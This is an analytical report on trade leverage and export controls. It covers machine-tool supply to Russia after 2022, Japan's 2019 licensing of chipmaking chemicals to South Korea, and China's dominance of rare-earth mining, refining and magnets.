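Russia was still importing most of its machine tools when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western suppliers then largely stopped selling to it directly. S&P Global puts German exports of machine tools to Russia at $107 million in 2021, $4 million in 2023 and $1,000 in the first five months of 2024.

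Chinese suppliers took over. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) puts China's share of Russia's foreign machine tools at 20% before the invasion, 62% at the end of 2022 and 71% in 2024. A Ukrainian research group puts it at 80% to 90% for 2023 and 2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. These shares don't show whether Russia was getting far fewer machines overall, since China's share could have risen just because the Germans had left. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia Talks Self-Reliance, But 98% of Its Machine Tools Bought in 2024* reports that Rostec, the Russian state arms group, complains of cheap imports from China, India and Turkey undercutting its own machines, which suggests that Russia was not short of ordinary machine tools.

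Western and Japanese machines also kept reaching Russia by indirect routes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia circumvents Western sanctions for production of military technology by importing equipment* traces resale through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024) found brokers in such countries supplying Russian arms contractors, as well as the Russian subsidiaries of foreign toolmakers that had supposedly left. The Insider reports that shipments of the Japanese brand Tsugami's machines to Russia through China grew about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024, although Japan had banned all exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia in April 2023. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $18 billion*, EU restrictions don't fully cover the Turkish and Asian subsidiaries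 of European makers.

Some Chinese machine tools contain the parts that Russia finds hardest to replace. UNITED24 Media's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (2026) describes controllers from Siemens of Germany and Fanuc of Japan reaching Russian arms plants inside these machines. Thousands of Chinese toolmakers buy the controllers legally, and neither company has shown much willingness to give up that market.

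Spare parts were harder to find at first. Figures in Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Machine Tools Serve as Russia’s Safety Net* show Russian imports of some machine-tool parts falling from $106 million in 2021 to $57 million in 2022. Imports recovered to $76 million in the first eleven months of 2023, about 78% of the 2021 rate. But these customs categories mostly cover tool holders and attachments, so the figures are weak evidence about the supply of spindles or controllers.

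Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian agencies and campaigners, who want tighter sanctions and so have reason to emphasise the leaks. The same sources report that Russia still depends on its older machines. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) cites Ukrainian military intelligence, which identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80% had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion.

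China may now have some leverage of its own. OSINTukraine's *China halts high-precision machine tool exports to Russia as trade ties cool* (2025) relays a Russian dealer's unconfirmed claim that China has quietly stopped sending Russia machines accurate to 3 or 4 microns.

### Machines that lock when someone moves them

Japanese makers have tried to stop resale with a device inside the machine. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* describes Mazak's version, which the company said it would fit to every machine it made. Each time someone installs or moves the machine, it won't run until someone enters a new passcode from Mazak. A Mazak patent application by Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues describes a sensor that detects when the machine has rotated, since a machine weighing several tonnes is hard to load onto a lorry without rotating it. DMG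 MORI, a Japanese-German maker, says in *Export Control* that all its machines carry a GPS-based detector.

A lock like this gives the maker some control after the sale, much as servicing does for ASML. But it can't detect a change in what the owner makes. A Russian plant that legally installed a machine in 2015 could now cut missile parts on it without moving it, so the lock wouldn't trigger. If StateWatch's figure is right, this could be true of most Western machines in Russian arms plants. A dealer willing to break export law may also supply an unlock code. A determined owner with good engineers could replace the whole controller, though the machine would lose the compensation data that made it accurate.

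### China, grade by grade

China is strong in ordinary machine tools. Its exports reached $23.18 billion in 2025, up 6.7%, and its imports $10.3 billion, up 1.4%, according to Chinese industry figures relayed by AMT, an American trade association. These totals include cutting tools and abrasives as well as machines. Jiemian News' *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom* quotes an estimate that Chinese machines can now meet about 90% of market demand.

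Jiemian News reports that European, Japanese and American makers still control about 70% of the global market for high-end machine tools, especially in high-precision finishing. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful* (2025) lists high-end machine tools among the products for which China still depends heavily on foreign firms. All About Industries, a trade publication, says that China makes only about 20% of the high-end computer-controlled machines it uses, and that state media expect that share to reach 60% by 2030.

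Those percentages depend on what counts as high-end. CIC's *China’s CNC Machine Tool Industry Report* notes that China has no official standard for grading machine tools. A draft prospectus filed with the Hong Kong exchange uses five simultaneous axes as a mark of the top grade. A five-axis machine can still be inaccurate, so China could reach 60% by that measure while its engine makers kept importing machines for their most demanding parts.

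China may also be replacing foreign machines faster than the foreign parts inside them. AMT's part-year figures for 2025 show that Chinese imports of metal-cutting machines fell by 6.7% to $1.14 billion, while imports of controllers rose by 9.1% to $240 million. Imports of other core components fell by about 6%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every part. Some Chinese firms are replacing the parts too. Bork's *Kede CNC Builds the AI Brain for China's Five-Axis Machines* describes a company that makes both its own five-axis machines and their controllers, partly for aviation and defence.

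Western and Japanese suppliers have very little leverage left over ordinary machines, because Russia found another source within about a year. They still have a technical lead in the most accurate machines, but using it against China would require Japan, Germany, Switzerland and several others to give up sales there together. Japan alone sold China $3.49 billion of machine tools and related goods in 2025. A ban would also take effect slowly, because a well-kept machine tool can work for twenty years or more and China has been buying the best ones for decades.

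## What happened when Japan restricted three chipmaking chemicals in 2019?

Japanese firms face much less competition in some of the chemicals used in chips and screens than in machine tools. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter export licensing for three of these chemicals (photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide), but only for sales to South Korea. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) reports that chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. Yet customs data in the study show that South Korea spent only about $73 million on Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018.

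### Licences, not a ban

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour during the Second World War. The Japanese government objected that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. But when Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the licensing change, it gave security reasons. It cited a loss of trust between the two countries and unspecified "inappropriate" incidents involving exports to South Korea.

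Before 4 July 2019, a Japanese exporter could cover repeated shipments with one bulk licence, usually valid for three years. From that date, it needed a separate licence for each contract and had to tell METI who would use the chemical. Japan never banned the exports. Kim (2024) writes in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* that Japan enforced no actual restriction in nearly four years.

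But a delayed licence can work like a temporary ban. The first reviews took about 15 days for polyimide, 30 to 40 for photoresist and 50 to 90 for hydrogen fluoride gas, according to CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls to the Republic* (2019), a defence of the policy by a Japanese export-control centre. Exporters of liquid hydrogen fluoride were still waiting on 1 November, four months after the change.

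The security grounds had some basis. Hydrogen fluoride is a raw material for the nerve agent sarin, and CISTEC counts 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods from South Korea since 2015, though only two involved hydrogen fluoride. It also cites trade data showing that Korean chipmakers bought 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018 and sent about 4,000 of them to their own factories in China. That may have broken the terms of the Japanese licences, but it is far less serious than supplying the chemical for weapons. These cases also don't explain why METI chose to restrict a display material and a light-sensitive coating. The timing, and the choice of South Korea's most important industry, make the court rulings the more likely motive.

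South Korea retaliated after Japan dropped it from a list of preferred trading partners in August. It dropped Japan from its own list, complained to the World Trade Organization, and announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence, a decision it suspended in November. On 20 December 2019 METI eased the rules by allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales.

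The rest of the measures lasted until 2023. On 6 March that year, a new government in Seoul proposed that a Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, should compensate the forced labourers. Ten days later, after three days of talks, METI agreed to ease the controls, citing improvements in South Korea's own export controls (METI, *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held*, 2023). South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea*, 2023). All three chemicals returned to bulk licensing on 23 March (METI, *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation*, 2023). Kim dates the end to June, when the Japanese cabinet decided to put South Korea back on the preferred list. That decision took effect on 21 July, according to METI.

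### What the chemicals do, and why purity matters

Photoresist is the coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern. Light changes how easily the coating dissolves, so a developing liquid washes part of it away, and the rest protects the material beneath during etching. Smooth lines are harder to produce with EUV light because each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from an immersion machine. The same energy therefore arrives in about a fourteenth as many photons, and random variation in where they land affects the pattern more. Resist makers also need time on an EUV machine to test each new mixture, and few places have one available for this.

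Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride, as a gas or dissolved in water, to etch silicon oxide and clean wafers. Less pure grades are a bulk chemical, but chipmakers need it extremely pure because metal atoms left on a wafer can make transistors leak current. The industry grades purity by the number of nines in the percentage. A kilogram at 5N, or 99.999%, contains up to 10 milligrams of impurities, and one at 12N contains up to a billionth of a gram.

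Polyimide is a strong, heat-resistant plastic, and adding fluorine makes it more transparent. Manufacturers use fluorinated polyimide in flexible screens, so it is more a display material than a chipmaking one. M&Online's *意外と知られていない韓国経済制裁の対象となる「3品目」とは？* (2019) puts Japanese firms' share of the market at about 90%.

### How dependent was South Korea?

In July 2019, newspapers reported that Japan supplied 94% of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its imports of photoresist and 44% of its imports of hydrogen fluoride. CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019) gives these figures for the first five months of that year. Makioka and Zhang's customs data for 2018 show much lower shares.

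| Chemical | Press reports, January–May 2019 | Ten-digit Korean codes, January 2018–June 2019 | Six-digit codes, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 45% | 21% |
| Photoresist | 92% | 94% | 88% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 43% | 32% |

Most of the difference comes from what each customs category includes. Makioka and Zhang use six-digit codes, which are the same in every country but broad. Their polyimide code also covers many other plastics that South Korea can buy almost anywhere. Kim's ten-digit codes, in the middle column, are narrower and give figures close to those in the press for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. For polyimide, Kim uses a different heading, but neither heading separates fluorinated polyimide from other products.

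Even the press figure for hydrogen fluoride may have understated the dependence on Japan, because it combined different grades. M&A Online reports that more than 90% of the high-purity grade came from Japan. That figure deserves some caution, because one would then expect Japanese hydrogen fluoride to cost more than Chinese, but average import prices were $1.77 a kilogram for Japanese and $1.86 for Chinese.

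The figures for photoresist exaggerated how much trade the new rules covered. Licensing applied only to EUV resist and a few other types, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. CISTEC cites that small share to argue that the measure was minor. But EUV resist costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while imports of Japanese photoresist averaged $150 a kilogram in 2018, so even half a percent by weight would be more than a tenth of the value.

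### What happened to the trade

Makioka and Zhang compared monthly trade records from January 2018 to May 2021. A simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the licensing change with a slump in memory chips and then the pandemic. They therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in the affected trade with the change in similar trade that the policy didn't touch. In outline, their equation is

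ln(exports) = β × treated + country-month effects + product-month effects + country-product effects + error

"Treated" equals one for Japanese hydrogen fluoride going to South Korea, for example, and zero for comparable chemicals and other destinations. The country-month effects absorb anything that affected all these exports to a country in a given month, such as a recession. The product-month effects absorb swings in demand for one chemical everywhere, and the country-product effects absorb lasting differences, such as South Korea's large chip industry. Makioka and Zhang estimate β, the remaining change, for each quarter.

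For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, β was −3.44. The equation uses logarithms, so this means exports fell by 96.8% (e^−3.44 − 1 ≈ −0.968). They recovered slightly after that quarter. In an earlier version of the paper, Makioka and Zhang (2023) put the average fall from July 2019 to May 2021 at 87.9%, and Kim's unadjusted figures show about the same fall for the first eighteen months.

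A standard significance test can mislead when a policy affects only one or two products in one country. Makioka and Zhang therefore repeated the estimate 1,000 times, each time as if the policy had applied to a different product or destination. The fall in hydrogen fluoride exports was outside the range that contained 90% of these placebo results.

They also checked it with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected trade flows that had moved like Japanese hydrogen fluoride before July 2019, and the results agreed. Chinese hydrogen fluoride bought by South Korea made up about 38% of the mix, and a group of related Japanese chemicals made up another 38%. Chinese hydrogen fluoride is a questionable comparison because Korean buyers may have bought more of it because of the policy, which would exaggerate the effect. But the correction would be small because exports were so close to zero.

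Japanese exports of the other two chemicals did not fall comparably. Kim finds that South Korea's imports of photoresist from Japan rose 92% in the month of the announcement, dropped 66% two months later and returned to normal within about a year, which suggests stockpiling. Polyimide imports changed little at first. Makioka and Zhang had expected hydrogen fluoride exports to fall most, because METI reviews them more strictly as a chemical-weapons material and the new licences covered only a small part of the other two categories. The difference in exports is therefore weak evidence of which chemical was hardest to replace.

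South Korea also found new sources. Its imports of hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and the United States jumped. An earlier version of Makioka and Zhang's paper found that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6%, so some of the American supply may have been Japanese. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold, mostly because the average price went up, as one would expect if Samsung had started buying EUV resist there.

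Samsung bought enough photoresist from a Belgian supplier to last six to ten months. Makioka and Zhang call the Belgian purchases a successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because the supplier belonged to JSR, a Japanese resist maker, and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Kim seems right that the purchases didn't replace Japanese technology, but they did give Samsung a supply that could be shipped from Belgium to South Korea without a Japanese licence.

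Makioka and Zhang's estimates for chipmaking equipment are harder to believe. They imply that in the third quarter of 2019 South Korea's equipment imports fell by 98.6% from the Netherlands and 97.4% from Germany, while its equipment exports to China rose by 725%. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Korean firms put off buying machines they might lack the chemicals to run, and moved some production to their Chinese factories. But a Dutch machine cost almost $17 million on average in 2018, so a few deliveries can change a quarter's total. Demand for memory chips was also weak anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no noticeable break in the unadjusted import figures. South Korea's industry ministry said in October 2019 that it had no reports of actual damage to production.

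### Stockpile or switch?

Kim built a model to explain why Korean firms hoarded photoresist but replaced hydrogen fluoride. The new rules gave firms a reason to buy extra immediately, in case Japan later refused a licence, but the added paperwork also gave them a reason to buy elsewhere. In the model, a firm's choice depends mainly on how much of the chemical came from Japan at the start. A firm that gets nearly all of it from Japan cannot switch quickly, so it builds up stocks, while a firm that already has other suppliers orders more from them.

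The model reproduces the main import patterns for all three chemicals. It also predicts some changes in purchases of Japanese chemicals that the rules didn't cover, which suggests that Korean firms feared a wider dispute. But it sets Japan's initial share of hydrogen fluoride at 43%. If Japan supplied 90% of the grade that mattered, there were few other suppliers of that grade, and the model's explanation for the quick switch is weaker than it looks.

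Mizuho Bank's *Mizuho Short Industry Focus* (2023) offers another explanation. Korean chipmakers had known about the risk at least since the 2011 earthquake in Japan disrupted their supplies. They kept buying from Japan because imports worked well and testing a substitute meant stopping a profitable production line. The licensing change made the tests worth that cost. Japanese suppliers had also been reluctant to build plants in South Korea because they feared losing their technology.

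### South Korea's localisation programme

In August 2019 the South Korean government named 100 strategic materials, parts and machines, including the three chemicals, and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support their domestic production. In July 2020 it extended the list to 338 items and promised more than 5 trillion won for new technology by 2022.

Hydrogen fluoride was the first of the three chemicals that Korean firms began to replace. By early September 2019, Soulbrain and ENF Technology had purified Chinese acid to 5N and delivered it to Samsung. In January 2020 the Korean government announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce it at 12N, about the grade that the Japanese supplier Stella Chemifa advertises. SK Materials began producing hydrogen fluoride gas at 5N that June. Chipmakers dislike changing a material once it is part of a working process. This reluctance had protected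 Japanese suppliers, and it is also why Mizuho Bank doubts that Japan's exports will recover now that replacements are in use.

Korean firms could move this fast because they already had much of the skill. In *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found that listed Korean firms able to make the restricted materials added production capacity instead of spending more on research. They also found no evidence that government subsidies increased research, although the firms that received them became more profitable. The subsidies may have mattered less than the chipmakers' new willingness to buy from Korean suppliers.

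The change in polyimide imports is harder to interpret. A year after the restrictions, a South Korean trade association found that Japan still supplied over 90% of imports, but said this had little effect because many firms had localised the material (The Korea Times, 2020). If so, Japan had a large share of a shrinking trade. In the same year, Japan's share of photoresist imports fell by only six percentage points, compared with 33 for hydrogen fluoride.

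South Korea remained most dependent in EUV resist. Mizuho Bank's figures show that Japanese firms held the whole world market in both 2019 and 2021, despite a plan by the American company DuPont to develop and make it in South Korea. The Japanese firms did change where they produced it. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, another Japanese resist maker, began making it in South Korea in 2021, and JSR probably supplied Korean customers from Belgium. In July 2025, SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) still described the localisation effort as unfinished.

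### How much leverage did Japan have?

M&A Online concluded in September 2019 that Japan's pressure had failed, because Seoul hadn't given way over forced labour as Tokyo had expected. The compensation proposal of March 2023, which gave Japan much of what it wanted, came from a new South Korean president who wanted better relations with Japan. By then, South Korean factories had operated under the licences for more than three years. The trade dispute may have been part of the bargain, but a shortage of chemicals almost certainly didn't force the concession.

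Japan also used little of the power it had. It left most photoresist unrestricted, approved the licences it reviewed and eased the rules for photoresist within six months. In January 2023 the Korean trade newspaper ETNews quoted a display-industry official who said Japan could have stopped South Korea's OLED screen factories completely by withholding fine metal masks, the stencils used to deposit the screens' light-emitting material. One Japanese company supplied all of these masks. The official thought the consequences would have been too much for Japan. A full cutoff would also have deprived Japanese suppliers of some of their best customers and disrupted chip supplies worldwide.

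The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a real ban on photoresist or polyimide would have achieved. Supplies of hydrogen fluoride from Japan, however, did almost stop for a few months, and Korean customs recorded none in August 2019. Korean factories apparently kept running on stocks and new sources until domestic producers took over, which suggests that hydrogen fluoride gave Japan very little leverage, even though its market share looked strong.

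Japan's leverage lasted longest in EUV resist, where quality was hardest to match, but part of that leverage belongs to companies rather than the Japanese government. A plant in Belgium or South Korea can keep selling to Samsung without an export licence from Tokyo. METI could still stop Japanese firms from sending ingredients or new know-how to those plants, but the harm would come more slowly. Makioka and Zhang found that investment by four Japanese chemical firms' Korean subsidiaries doubled in 2019, while sales at the parent companies fell in each of the next three annual comparisons. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four firms and they also sell many other products, but a supplier that wants to keep its customers has an obvious reason to move production out of its government's reach.

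South Korea's new hydrogen fluoride also depends on a foreign supplier, because its producers make it by purifying anhydrous acid, much of which comes from China. In November 2019 ETNews warned that China could become a bigger threat to the Korean chip industry than Japan, which also imports its raw material.

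## Why does China still dominate rare earths when ores are found worldwide?

Korean chipmakers could buy hydrogen fluoride from several countries when Japanese supplies stopped, but buyers of rare earths have few choices besides China. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with similar chemistry, and despite the name, some are about as common in the Earth's crust as copper. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a data summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025, 69% of the world total. China has only about half of the known reserves, and Brazil and Australia also have large deposits.

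Four elements account for nearly all the money in rare earths. Neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare earths, are combined with iron and boron to make the strongest permanent magnets on the market. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths, keep these magnets from losing their magnetism when hot. An electric car's motor contains 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, according to *Rare earth elements*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Wind turbines, missiles and hard drives use them too. The IEA values the rare-earth market at about $6.4 billion a year, roughly the price of 26 EUV machines.

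### From ore to magnet

Most mines dig rare-earth ore out of hard rock, crush it and separate the useful minerals into a concentrate. A chemical plant breaks these minerals down, usually with strong acid, and removes impurities such as radioactive thorium. This leaves a mixture of rare earths, which a separation plant splits into individual oxides. Another plant turns the oxides into metal, often by passing a current through molten salt. The magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into flakes and grinds them to powder. It then presses the powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains, and heats it until they fuse into a sintered magnet, the kind used in car motors and wind turbines.

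China's share grows at each stage from mining to magnet-making. In 2024 it mined 60% of the four magnet elements, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the world's sintered magnets, according to the IEA. In 2005 it made about half of the magnets, and Japan made most of the rest.

A mine alone does little to reduce dependence on China. According to Johnston's figures, the United States mined 42,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2022 but produced only 95 tonnes of refined compounds and metals. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, was selling its concentrate to China.

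Miners also can't choose which rare earths they dig up. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, RUSI, 2026) gives the average make-up of bastnaesite, the main mineral at Mountain Pass. A kilogram of oxides separated from it would be worth about $13 at 2025 prices. Neodymium and praseodymium make up 16% of the weight but 91% of the value. Most of the remaining weight is cerium and lanthanum, which sell for $1 to $2 a kilogram. A plant would have to process more than three tonnes of these mixed rare earths to get one kilogram of dysprosium.

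### Twenty stages to split one pair

Rare earths are hard to separate because their atoms differ mainly in inner electrons that take little part in chemical reactions. Their ions get slightly smaller as the elements get heavier, and solvent extraction uses this difference. A plant dissolves the mixed rare earths in acid and stirs the solution with an oily liquid that binds the smaller ions a little more strongly. When the liquids settle into two layers, the oil holds slightly more of the heavier elements.

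The separation factor measures how well one such stage separates two elements. At a factor of 2, the ratio of the heavier element to the lighter one is twice as high in the oil as in the water. Plants link many stages in a row and send the two liquids through in opposite directions, so the gains multiply.

Suppose a plant wants both elements of a pair at 99.9% purity. The ratio between them has to be 999 to 1 at one end of the row and 1 to 999 at the other, so it has to change by a factor of 999², or about a million. The smallest possible number of stages is

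Stages = ln(999²) ÷ ln(separation factor)

This gives about 20 stages at a factor of 2 and about 34 at a factor of 1.5. The table shows the results for other factors and purities.

| Separation factor | Stages for 99% purity | Stages for 99.9% | Stages for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 2 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| 1.3 | 35 | 53 | 70 |

With the usual industrial liquids, most pairs of neighbouring rare earths have separation factors between about 1.3 and 3. The factor for neodymium and praseodymium is near the bottom of that range. Either works in magnets, so refiners usually avoid the expense of splitting them and sell a mixture known as NdPr.

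Real plants need many more stages than the table shows. The formula assumes that every stage works perfectly and that the plant sends all its purified liquid back through the row instead of taking any out as product. Each additional element also needs another row. Sanderson says a full separation can take hundreds of stages, and the IEA reports that heavy rare earths can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones.

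The method is public, but running it well takes practice. A change in one tank's acidity can take weeks to affect the last tank in the row. In the 1970s Xu Guangxian, a chemist at Peking University, worked out how to calculate the stages and flows in advance, which saved Chinese plants much of the trial and error. The IEA still lists the chemical data needed to design separation plants as one of the gaps in knowledge outside China.

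### Clays, pollution and a tax refund

China gets most of its own heavy rare earths from clays in the south of the country. Weathering has broken down granite and left rare-earth ions clinging loosely to the clay, so miners can wash them out with a salt solution. Hard-rock mines cost nearly twice as much to build for the same output, and about three times as much to run. The clays are also richer in dysprosium and terbium. In S&P Global's *Rare earth geology tilts global playing field toward China* (2026), Peter Cook, a geologist at the Breakthrough Institute, says China "got lucky" with them.

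Sanderson argues instead that decades of deliberate policy created China's dominance. The clays help explain how China became the main source of heavy rare earths, but they explain less of its position today. China's own deposits are depleted, and it has closed most of the mines because of pollution and illegal digging. Chinese plants now separate ore from Myanmar, which refineries in other countries could in principle have bought.

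For years, Chinese producers also paid little for the environmental damage they caused. Miners often pump ammonium sulphate into hillsides, and without careful controls it carries heavy metals into the groundwater. Processing hard-rock ore leaves radioactive waste. The IEA finds that breaking down and dissolving this ore costs 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China, largely because of stricter environmental rules, more expensive chemicals and energy, and waste handling.

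China's tax system also favours its magnet makers. Chinese prices for rare earths include 13% value-added tax, which the government refunds on exported magnets but not on exported oxides or metals. If a Chinese and a foreign magnet maker each buy material for $113 in China, the Chinese firm gets $13 back when it exports the magnet. The foreign firm pays 13% more for the same material, which gives it a reason to move its factory to China.

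Beijing can also move prices without restricting exports, because it sets quotas for mining and separation. Since 2024 only two state-backed groups have received them. The government raised the mining quota to 255,000 tonnes in 2023 and 270,000 in 2024. The average price of NdPr oxide fell from $124 a kilogram in 2022 to $55 in 2024, though demand probably played a part. A foreign producer with costs of $80 a kilogram would have made a good profit in 2022 and lost money two years later. Investors know prices could fall again, so they hesitate to fund new mines even when prices are high. In 2025 China extended the quotas to imported ore and didn't publish that year's figures.

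Few foreign plants survived this competition, so engineers outside China had few places to practise. China has made it harder for them to catch up by restricting exports of processing technology since at least 2002. It banned exports of processing and refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The IEA says the rules announced that December cover nearly every step, including magnet-making equipment.

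### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped, although Beijing never admitted to an embargo. Japan released the captain on 24 September, within days of the first reports of the halt. But China had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so it's impossible to say how much the embargo contributed to his release.

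Prices rose for buyers everywhere. Sanderson reports that dysprosium oxide went from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, and attributes this to the embargo. China's export quotas are probably a better explanation. The government had cut them by about 40% for 2010 before the boats collided, and the price peaked long after shipments to Japan had resumed.

The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization in 2012 about China's export quotas and duties on rare earths. The WTO ruled against China in 2014. China dropped the export quotas and duties the next year but kept its production quotas.

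By then prices had collapsed. Illegal Chinese mines had kept selling, and the high prices had pushed buyers to use less and look for alternatives. The IEA says Japan's policies cut its demand for rare earths to 30% below the 2010 level. Molycorp, the American company that had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015.

The Australian company Lynas survived with Japanese help. In 2011 the state agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz provided it with $250 million, and later eased the terms of its loan when prices were low. Lynas mines its ore in Australia, separates most of it in Malaysia and sells much of the output to Japan. Even so, China supplied about 76% of Japan's rare-earth imports in January 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Sanderson cites.

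China regained its dominance because most buyers went back to the cheapest seller once the shortage ended. World demand for the magnet elements has also doubled since 2015, and China now accounts for nearly 60% of that demand. Its car and household appliance makers give its magnet factories a large domestic market.

### Licences, suspensions and the controls on Japan

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain these elements. The rule left out neodymium and praseodymium. The table lists this and other Chinese mineral controls.

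| Measure | Announced | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences |
| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | April 2025 | Never suspended, but some exporters have general licences |
| Licences for five more rare earths, for processing equipment and technology, and for some goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended in November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |
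| Ban on selling Japan goods that could strengthen its armed forces | January 2026 | China listed 40 Japanese companies for a ban or closer checks in February |

The October rules would have applied outside China too. A company in Vietnam, for example, would have needed China's permission to export a listed product to Germany if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the product's value. China suspended these rules for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

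The ban on sales to Japan followed remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about defending Taiwan. The magnet maker TDK is among the companies that now face closer checks.

China has also kept some restrictions on the United States. It still bans sales to American military users of the minerals covered by the suspension, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in a VOA report. In November 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said it remained important for China to fully carry out its rare earth commitments, according to The National.

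### Magnets recovered, but heavy rare earths stayed scarce

Chinese magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier, according to customs data in Keen and Georges (2026). Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut output or stopped production lines. China then began to grant licences, and exports reached 5,952 tonnes in December. Total magnet exports for 2025 were higher than in 2024.

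Exports of the heavy rare earths themselves recovered much less. China exported no dysprosium oxide in May, and in early 2026 exports of some controlled materials were still below normal. A German carmaker could again buy finished Chinese magnets, but a Japanese or American magnet maker struggled to get the dysprosium to make its own. Prices outside China rose far above those inside it. This helps new foreign refineries, which can charge more, but hurts the magnet factories that would be their customers.

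The timing of China's April controls points to retaliation against the tariffs, but Sanderson suggests that China may also have been protecting its own supply, since shipments from Myanmar had collapsed the month before. Sanderson also thinks the controls probably influenced Trump's decision to lower tariffs on China.

The export licences also give China information, because applicants have to say who will use the material and for what. German carmakers had to promise in writing, for each batch of magnets, that they wouldn't use them for military purposes. Chinese officials may now know more about some foreign supply chains than the companies at the end of them. This is close to what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

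The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure is best read as an upper limit on direct sales losses, because it assumes that China grants no licences and counts the full sale price of every car, aircraft or phone that depends on rare-earth magnets, without allowing for stockpiles or substitutes. But even a thousandth of that loss, $6.5 billion, would exceed the yearly value of the rare-earth market.

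A stockpile would be cheap by comparison. The IEA estimates that all countries outside China could store a year's worth of their exposed imports at a net running cost of about $200 million. That stockpile would have covered the months-long delays of 2025, but not the roughly eight years it takes on average to open a new mine.

### China's own weak point

China depends on Myanmar for much of its heavy rare earths. Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024. That October the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force, seized important mining areas near the Chinese border and then put a 20% levy on exports. In March 2025 shipments to China were just over 300 tonnes, 89% lower than a year earlier. China closed border crossings in response, but trade picked up again in April as the two sides talked.

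The rebels have some leverage, but they have almost no buyers outside China, because hardly anyone elsewhere can separate heavy rare earths. They also rely on trade across the Chinese border. Stopping the trade hurts both sides, which may be why it recovered so quickly.

Chinese and foreign magnet makers are both trying to use less of the heavy elements. A factory can coat a magnet's surface with dysprosium and heat it, so that the dysprosium spreads along the boundaries between grains, where a hot magnet usually starts to fail. This takes less dysprosium than mixing it through the whole magnet. Many magnet makers also began replacing the controlled elements with holmium after April 2025. China then included holmium in its October controls, so the substitution would have given them little protection if those rules had taken effect.

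### How much can MP Materials and Lynas supply?

Production outside China is growing from a low base. Johnston estimates that the United States mined 51,000 tonnes in 2025 and produced 8,900 tonnes of refined compounds and metals, about twice as much as in 2024. In 2025, MP Materials stopped selling concentrate to China, began producing NdPr metal commercially, and opened a magnet factory in Texas. It planned to start commissioning a plant for dysprosium and terbium in mid-2026.

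Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, which Sanderson describes as the first commercial separation of heavy rare earths outside China. It is building a plant there to process about 5,000 tonnes of heavy rare-earth feedstock a year, but only part of that will be dysprosium and terbium. Keen and Georges cite an analyst who expects shortages of heavy rare earths outside China to continue through 2027.

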